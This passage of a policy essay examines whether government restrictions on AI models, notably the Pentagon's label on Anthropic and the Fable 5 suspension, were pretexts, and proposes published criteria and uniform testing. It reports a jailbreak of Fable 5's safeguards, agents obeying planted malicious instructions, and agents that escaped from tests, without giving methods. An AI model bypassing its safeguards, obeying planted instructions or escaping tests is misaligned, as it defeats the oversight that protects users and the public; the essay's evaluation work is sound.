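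The two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Judge Lin inferred that the publicity had provoked the Pentagon, because the contract restrictions were old, while Judge Katsas inferred that the refusal had provoked it, because the publicity was old. But Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. To tell which one provoked the Pentagon, a court would need to know how the Pentagon treated a company that refused quietly, or one that criticized it and signed. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other vendor raised the same concerns, so there was probably no such company.

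Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he may have used the label mainly to win a contract dispute, a motive that fits neither side's account perfectly. He offered to spare Anthropic the label if it signed by the deadline, but signing would not have made it harder for the company to tamper with its models. If his main aim was to win the dispute, fear of sabotage was a pretext even if he did not care what Amodei said in public. Katsas's view of the risk is easier to reconcile with the ultimatum, because the danger he described included restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and a new contract would have removed some of them.

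Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of speech. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

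The Pentagon reaffirmed the label on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, and Anthropic challenged that decision too. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government also appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction, but the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of subcontracts for its work, but Judge Lin's ruling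 bars the wider bans.

### When hostile words are not enough

In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, although the president had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The five-justice majority asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on something other than hostility to Muslims. It decided that the policy could, partly because several agencies had first reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. The president has unusually wide powers over the admission of foreigners, so the case is an uncertain guide to disputes with American companies. But it does show that the government has a far easier task if it only has to prove that an honest official could have made the decision than if it has to prove that the actual official would have made it without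 the improper motive.

Biden v. Texas (2022) concerned the decision to stop making asylum seekers wait in Mexico. A lower court had rejected the Biden administration's first attempt to end the policy, and Texas claimed that the second decision was a foregone conclusion. The Supreme Court answered that an official may begin with a preference. The government cited this case to defend Hegseth, but Judge Lin pointed out that the Biden administration had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied, whereas the Pentagon took one business day.

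She also had to distinguish a 2026 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind her. In American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump, unions challenged an executive order that ended collective bargaining at many agencies on national-security grounds. The talking points issued with the order were hostile to the unions, but the appeals judges found nothing retaliatory in the order itself and concluded that the president would have issued it anyway. In the Anthropic case, the president and Hegseth had expressed their hostility toward the company in the orders themselves.

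An official with a grudge could learn from these cases how to hide it. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticizes officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. If the official kept quiet, waited six weeks, got his assessment from the proper under secretary and ended all negotiations, he would remove most of the signs in the table. He would find it harder to hide that he had restricted one company over a risk its rivals shared, or that his penalties went beyond that risk.

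### What a court ruling cannot settle

Courts usually act after much of the damage is done. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures on March 26, four weeks after the announcements, and gave her final ruling after six months. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved a government project to a competitor's model. Six months is fast for such a case, and Anthropic could afford the lawyers, but a small developer might have signed instead of suing. The Commerce Department lifted its June export-control order the same month, before any court had ruled on it.

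Judges also decide whether a restriction is lawful, which is a separate question from whether the model is dangerous. Judge Lin did not decide whether Claude can safely control a weapon. A court applying Commerce v. New York could strike down a restriction on a dangerous model because the official gave a false reason for it, and a court that deferred to an agency's technical judgment could uphold an honest restriction on a harmless model.

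An agency that loses may keep its restriction in force while it tries again. In August the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a proper chance to respond before calling it a Chinese military company, but left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. Judge Lin was less lenient with the label on Anthropic because she found that Hegseth had violated the substance of the law as well as its procedures.

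Finally, courts largely can't apply these tests to some restrictions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of both State Farm and Commerce v. New York. If the Commerce Department sent Anthropic another order like the one in June, the company could still sue for retaliation or lack of due process, but it would have much more trouble getting a judge to review whether the department's reasoning was sound. The government could also answer with classified evidence that the company never sees.

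## Criteria published in advance

Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's label with a statute that defined a supply-chain risk, and the label did not fit the definition. Outsiders who suspect that a safety restriction on an AI model is a pretext can make a similar comparison only if the regulator has already published what would make a model too dangerous. An official with a grudge can still restrict a model after the criteria are published, but he has to find a test result that meets them or else violate them openly.

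### What a usable criterion contains

A usable criterion specifies which models it covers, how the regulator will test them, what result is too dangerous, and what will happen to a model that reaches it. It also needs a rule that amendments apply only to later cases. For example, using invented numbers, a regulator might cover every model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Testers would run each one against the same 20 simulated company networks. If a model broke into at least five of them without human help, its developer would have to delay general release for up to 60 days while it improved the safeguards.

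Each missing part gives discretion back to the official. Without a threshold, for example, he can call any result alarming. The rule on amendments is the easiest part to forget. Suppose a critic's model breaks into four networks and a favored company's model into three. An official who can lower the threshold to four after seeing the scores can use the published criterion as a pretext for restricting only the critic's model.

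In Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988), the US Supreme Court held that agencies generally can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyzes a framework that OpenAI proposed to Congress, points out that an agency must also give notice of changes to binding rules, take comments and justify each change. These requirements may not protect a company whose participation in a scheme is officially voluntary.

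A precise rule will miss some dangers that nobody foresaw, so a regulator needs some way to act outside it. The rule is still useful in those cases, because the regulator has to admit to making an exception.

### The federal framework

The natural place for such criteria in the United States is the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409, which the public has not seen. President Trump signed the order on June 2 and gave officials 60 days to write the framework and prepare the classified benchmarks of hacking ability used to decide which models are "covered." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser, before deciding which models qualify. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model instead of 30, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial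 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered model and that narrow criteria could leave gaps. The order, as published in the Federal Register, also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government just for ignoring its own threshold.

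On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been finished by its August 1 deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official added that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day the White House went over the framework with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, although *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

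The public knows the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed (its developer keeps the weights private) and has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a person familiar with the briefing said that neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national-security risks had a clear definition. Companies should submit nearly finished models, which officials from several parts of the government will review together. If the leaks are complete, the framework settles very little. "State-of-the-art" could include one company's model and exclude a rival's that scored a point lower. The classified threshold may be exact, but only people with access to it can tell whether the NSA director applied it.

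In early September, OpenAI released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The public could learn how OpenAI classified Astra, but the secrecy kept it from learning whether the government considered the model covered or what the review had found.

### The letter and the lawsuit

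Twenty-eight organizations asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included progressive groups such as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, but also Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favor light regulation and are usually closer to Republicans. Those last two signatures carry more weight because the administration can't easily dismiss the groups as partisan opponents. The 28 organizations accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements and operating details. They warned that sharing these only with the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture.

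Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that has often opposed the administration in court, had already sued for the framework on September 1. It had requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that companies shut out of the arrangements can't know why, and that the public can't tell whether favoritism explains who gets early access to new models. The group asked for the framework's text, the terms, the names of participants and the rules for choosing "trusted partners," the outside organizations that may use a model before its general release. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

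The government refused on October 30 to release any of its records on the framework, despite a September agreement with the group, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28, mostly emails, notified AI companies which partners the government had cleared. The only record of the government's legal authority was a draft of an executive order from May. As of November 6, the White House had published no version of the framework, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

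### The government's reasons for secrecy

The government says that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. It also cites the confidentiality of business records, the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and a 2015 law that protects shared cybersecurity information.

These reasons for secrecy are strongest for the benchmarks. A published list of hacking tests could show hostile governments which attacks worry the NSA most and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train their models on the published tests, or train them to fall just short of the threshold. The business-records argument is plausible too, because the government says it drew up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. This argument supports hiding the partners' names but does little to explain why the rules for choosing them must be secret.

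The case for withholding the framework's text is weaker. The national security exemption covers only classified information, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it or added classified details since then, so withholding it under this exemption would not necessarily contradict that description. The Supreme Court held in NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975) that the exemption for internal deliberation protects discussions before a decision but not the policy an agency then adopts. The separate privilege for presidential communications is broader and may give the government a better argument.

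The secrecy is only weak evidence of a pretext. Officials who work with the NSA tend to classify things whatever their motives, and the administration may want to avoid arguments with outsiders. The secrecy mainly deprives honest officials of a way to prove their honesty. The government could keep the test questions secret and later show by technical means that nobody had altered them. It could publish everything else on those seven pages that an adversary could not use.

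### Public criteria in California, New York and Europe

Other governments have published far more about their criteria. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A Code of Practice sets out how to assess such risks, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025.

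| Part of the criterion | US federal framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Reportedly closed, "state-of-the-art" models with national-security risks | More than 10^26 training operations | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can add others |
| Test | Classified | The developer chooses it and describes it publicly | The developer runs it under the Code; the Commission can run its own |
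| Dangerous result | Classified | The developer sets its own threshold | The developer sets risk levels; the Commission can disagree |
| Consequence | Officially none | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no power to block a model | Fines, restriction or recall |
| Amendments | Unknown | The legislature changes the law; developers must explain changes to their own frameworks within 30 days | The Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the member states' Council objects |

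All of these published rules define precisely what they cover but are much vaguer about what counts as dangerous. A company can calculate whether European law applies to its model, but not what score would lead the Commission to recall it. The American state laws avoid this problem by giving officials no power to stop a release. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its law that would have created such a power. It banned the deployment of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," and a hostile attorney general could have interpreted "unreasonable" broadly. Lawmakers removed the ban in later negotiations with the governor.

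Precise coverage rules are still useful. At least in California, an official can't decide that a critic's small model needs supervision. Everyone can notice if he exempts a friend's large one. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it must apply listed factors such as the number of users, and the company may ask it to reconsider after six months.

### The American complaint against Europe

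American officials say that European technology rules single out American companies. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. That August, President Trump wrote that Europe's digital rules were designed to harm American technology and gave China's largest companies "a complete pass." The European Commission replied that its rules apply to every company operating in Europe. A spokesman noted that its three latest decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, were about AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all of Chinese origin.

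That is a good answer on China, but it doesn't show that a European company would get the same treatment as an American one. The history of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, also gives the complaint some support. Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered it through the European Parliament, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that it should focus on the five biggest American firms and perhaps Alibaba. He didn't want to add a European company just to please President Biden. When the Commission named the first companies under the law in 2023, five of the six were American and the other was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

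The complaint is harder to sustain against the AI Act. Its threshold is a number of training operations, which applies regardless of the developer's nationality, and most of the models above it are American largely because American companies train most of the biggest models. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Code, while Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A better test will come when a European model fails in a way that an American one has. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests, and if a Mistral agent did the same, outsiders could see whether the Commission questioned Mistral as quickly.

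### The vaccine standard of October 2020

The FDA, the American drug regulator, faced a similar problem of trust during the COVID-19 pandemic. The law on emergency authorization requires only a reasonable belief that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which gives officials wide discretion. President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine might be ready before the election on November 3, and many people feared that he would force one through.

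The FDA told manufacturers what evidence it expected. It had announced in June that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. In September it sent the White House stricter guidance, which asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. The guidance also asked for at least five severe cases of the disease in the placebo group, so the FDA could judge whether the vaccine prevented serious illness. The White House held the guidance up, and Trump said he might not approve it. On October 6 the FDA put the criteria in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day, though Trump called it a "political hit job."

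No company had yet applied, and nobody knew which vaccine would work, so the FDA couldn't have written the standard to favor one firm. Officials also published it against the president's wishes, which an agency trying to please him probably wouldn't have done. The standard then constrained the companies. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had expected to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, but announced on October 16 that the company would not apply before the third week of November, when it would have the required two months of safety data. Pfizer applied on November 20 with a vaccine that was 95% effective. The outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favor, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11.

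Trump's suspicion was plausible, though. The large trials had begun in late July, so by September anyone could work out that a two-month follow-up would end after the election. The FDA had a medical reason for the two-month rule, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Its answer to Trump would have been stronger if it had published the rule before the trials began.

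An earlier decision by the same agency shows what can happen without such a standard. On August 23, the eve of the Republican convention, the FDA authorized treatment with plasma from recovered patients without a randomized trial showing that it worked. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, exaggerated the benefits at the announcement and apologized the next day. The comparison can't prove that the published criteria made the difference, because regulators are more careful with a vaccine for healthy people. Nine vaccine makers had also publicly promised in September not to apply before their large trials showed that their products were safe and effective.

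### Plan B and the agency's own standards

Published standards can also expose interference after a decision, as they did in the dispute over the emergency contraceptive Plan B. The FDA's regulations allow a drug to be sold without a prescription if people can use it safely and effectively by following the label. In December 2003 the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor of selling Plan B without a prescription. In May 2004 a senior official overruled the staff who had reviewed the application and rejected it because he wanted more data on young adolescents.

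Congress's investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the refusal with the FDA's usual practice. Between 1994 and 2004, the FDA's advisers considered 23 applications to sell a drug without a prescription, and Plan B was the only one the agency rejected against their advice. FDA reviewers told the GAO that the agency had previously been willing to apply data from older adolescents to younger ones. Some said that their superiors had decided to refuse before the reviews were finished, which the superiors denied.

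In Tummino v. Torti (2009), federal judge Edward Korman relied heavily on these departures. He found that the FDA had not acted in good faith, criticized the White House's unusual involvement, and ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription. The FDA later concluded that the pill was safe for girls of any age who could become pregnant. In December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency. Korman ruled against the government again in Tummino v. Hamburg (2013), calling her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." The administration dropped its appeal that June.

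Officials from both parties interfered, and the same standard exposed the interference in both cases. An official can always give a medical-sounding reason for a single decision, but it is far harder to explain why that reason applies to one drug and to none of the others that went through the same process. The FDA had decades of decisions to compare, while AI regulators have hardly any, so at first they will have to rely more on written criteria than on precedent. The standards also did not prevent the interference. Ten years passed between the advisers' vote and the end of the case, whereas Bourla had to change his plans within days. Agencies and companies can comply with a numerical threshold much faster than a judge can work out an agency's usual practice from its past decisions.

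### How published criteria fail

A regulator can publish criteria in advance and still write them with one company in mind. The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or close it in the United States named both companies. It also set general criteria for other apps controlled by hostile countries, but exempted companies whose apps mainly publish reviews of products, businesses or travel. TikTok objected that such apps can collect personal data too. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, partly because Congress need not address a whole problem at once. An odd exemption is still a warning sign for someone judging motive rather than legality. A useful check is to ask how each clause relates to the danger. The number of users clearly affects how much data an app can collect, but it is hard to see why publishing hotel reviews would.

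Companies can also comply with the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia soon sold a version with a slower connection, the A800, which remained very useful for training AI. The department replaced the criterion a year later. Volkswagen cheated by selling diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and cleaned up their exhaust while it was running. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. American regulators kept the published limits and announced that they would add driving conditions that manufacturers couldn't predict.

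An AI regulator can publish the kind of test, the passing score and the consequence of failing, and keep the individual tasks secret. But it has to draw every developer's tasks from the same pool, or an official could use the secrecy to give a critic the hardest ones.

Criteria also become outdated quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American ones although its training took only about 3 × 10^24 operations by outside estimates, less than a third of the European threshold. Meanwhile, models above the threshold became common. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025, up from only a few in mid-2023.

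An out-of-date threshold can give the regulator back the discretion that the criterion was supposed to remove. If nearly every new model can do what once seemed alarming, officials must either restrict them all or choose which companies to pursue, and they can choose out of a grudge without breaking the rule. A threshold based on uplift would stay current for longer, because it would rise as the available models improved. But someone would have to keep measuring those models, and Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards can be influenced by the most technically capable party before it. Setting revision dates in advance would help, because officials could not then time a change to follow a particular company's test result.

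## The same tests for all comparable models

A published threshold does little to rule out a pretext if the regulator tests only the model it wants to restrict. The central question in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was how they compared with rival models, and outsiders still know only part of the answer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and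 heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

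Accounts of June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

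The next day, David Sacks gave the government's fullest public account, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then issued the order "reluctantly." He thought the refusal odd for a company that had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Anthropic disputes that the finding justified the request, but it does not seem to dispute that it kept the models running after officials asked it to stop.

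Lutnick based the order partly on a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm thought the models' reported abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for this concern, but it knew of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner. Three of the department's own advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export control. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

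Officials may also have had a security reason they did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. If officials issued the order because of that worry, the jailbreak was a pretext in the strict sense, although the real motive was neither a grudge nor a favor. No test of Fable 5's safeguards could have revealed that motive.

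### What the comparisons found

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and reported its results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

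These results are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because Anthropic reran only the tasks in Amazon's report. A bypass that only matches other models on easy software might produce much better results than they can on difficult software. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that would have settled the matter. Testers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not, then see whether people using the jailbroken Fable 5 did better than people using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

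Officials compared the models differently. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national-security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. The official was describing what a model can do without safeguards, while Anthropic was describing how much of that ability the jailbreak released. Both claims could be true, so a regulator would have to test both.

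It is unclear how much the government measured before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on a risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center, CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, although CAISI may have meant only that the safeguards were strong by industry standards.

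On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also made security commitments, according to DW. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented," but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes had persuaded officials.

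### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that the government and the industry had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain**: how much uplift it gives an attacker.
- **Breadth**: how many different attacks it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
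- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The total places the jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used server software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored above 0 because no other tool could find it, but one that did so today would score 0 because every security scanner already detects it.

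Counting only what a jailbreak adds is the right principle, but Anthropic stands to benefit from it, because Amazon's finding would probably score at or near 0 on Anthropic's evidence. The draft also lets reviewers raise a score if they think it understates the danger, but never lower it. An official who controlled the scoring could use this discretion against a critic, so outsiders would need some measurement to compare with the official's judgment.

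### How to run a uniform test

A regulator starts with a rule for choosing which models to test. To measure uplift, it needs the most capable models that the same users can already get, whoever made them. To guard against favoritism, it has to test every model that might cross the threshold, including those with few users. The rule could cover, for example, every model released in the past year that scores within ten points of the top model on a public benchmark, so that officials don't have to choose models individually.

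The regulator then decides which tasks to use, and how many, before it sees any results. The choice of tasks can change the ranking, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates. CAISI ran the same two hacking tests on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's earlier Mythos-class model. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in a web browser's code, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 41%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, a difference small enough to be chance. An official who chose the test after seeing these scores could have called either model more dangerous.

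Testers also have to put equal effort into drawing out each model's abilities. They should give every model the same computing budget and comparable tools. A tester who spends a month on a critic's model and an afternoon on a friend's can make the critic's model look more capable when the two are equal. Even the choice of prompt can affect scores. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI did not use a prompt that its developer had supplied. Testers should take the same care with safeguards. CAISI turned off the American models' external filters to measure their full abilities, and tested safeguards on the versions that the public can use.

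A regulator can't save time by using developers' own scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, partly because they depended on internal testing tools and large computing budgets. Other leading developers have similar practices.

Whoever scores the results should not know which model produced them. This matters a great deal when people grade how useful an answer would be to a terrorist, and little when a computer can check whether an attack worked. Someone outside the scoring team can replace the models' names with codes and reveal the names once the scores are final. Experienced graders may still recognize a model's style, so the regulator should also keep the answers for someone else to regrade.

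Finally, the regulator measures uplift by subtracting the best available rival's score from the new model's score. The gap will vary somewhat by chance, so the rule has to specify how certain the regulator must be.

### An example with 200 tasks

Imagine that a regulator gives every model the same 200 hacking tasks. Under its published rule, it will restrict a model if the lower end of the 95% range for the gap is above 15 points. With n tasks per model, and scores p₁ for the new model and p₂ for its best rival, the usual approximate formula for the range is:

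(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| New model | Best rival | Tasks | Gap in points | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 29% | 200 | 2 | −7 to 11 | No restriction |
| 60% | 30% | 200 | 30 | 21 to 39 | Restrict |
| 50% | 30% | 200 | 20 | 11 to 29 | No restriction |
| 50% | 30% | 1,000 | 20 | 16 to 24 | Restrict |

If the new model scores 31% and its rival scores 29% on the same test, the regulator has no grounds to restrict the new model, even if 31% sounds alarming on its own. If the new model scores 60% and its rival 30%, the regulator has to restrict the new model, even if its developer is a friend of the president.

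The last two rows have identical scores but opposite decisions. With only 200 tasks, a model must lead a rival that scores 30% by nearly 25 points before the rule applies. An official who could choose the number of tasks after a trial run could therefore choose whether the model is restricted. The rule also favors the developer when the results are uncertain. A more cautious regulator might restrict any model whose range reaches above 15 points, which would cover the 50% model even with 200 tasks. Either policy is defensible if the regulator adopts it before the tests.

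The formula treats the two scores as independent. Since both models attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison would usually give a narrower range.

The result depends just as much on which rival models the regulator includes. In CAISI's browser test, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points and Opus 4.8 by 19. By the same arithmetic, the lower ends of the ranges for those leads are about 13 and 16 points. The invented rule would therefore restrict Mythos Preview only if the regulator left out GPT-5.5.

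### The evaluation of DeepSeek

A regulator can apply the same test to every model and still serve a political purpose by choosing which models to report on. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

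The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so CAISI included the American ones only for comparison. Lutnick announced the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted."

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science." He makes open models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in the argument. He complained that the evaluation used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce, left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and checked for Chinese government narratives but not for American bias.

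His complaint about open models is overstated, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open. But one model is a small sample for judging whether DeepSeek is unusually unsafe or open models generally are. Private benchmarks are also defensible, because developers can't train on them. His strongest complaint is about bias, because a uniform test would have asked every model about subjects that are sensitive for several governments, including the American one.

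None of this makes the 94% figure wrong. An outsider could accept every number in the evaluation and still doubt that CAISI would have published a similar evaluation about an American company with the same weaknesses.

CAISI's later work gives more reason for confidence. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and controlled the models' computing budgets and surrounding software. The tests put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made it look about two months behind. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 found that publicly known attacks never hijacked the model. An agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left those findings out.

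### Open models

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. In August 2026, sources told Axios that the federal review framework covered only closed models and explicitly ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. By October, Lambert, who follows open models closely, was writing about new regulatory controls in the United States and China, so the exclusion may not have lasted.

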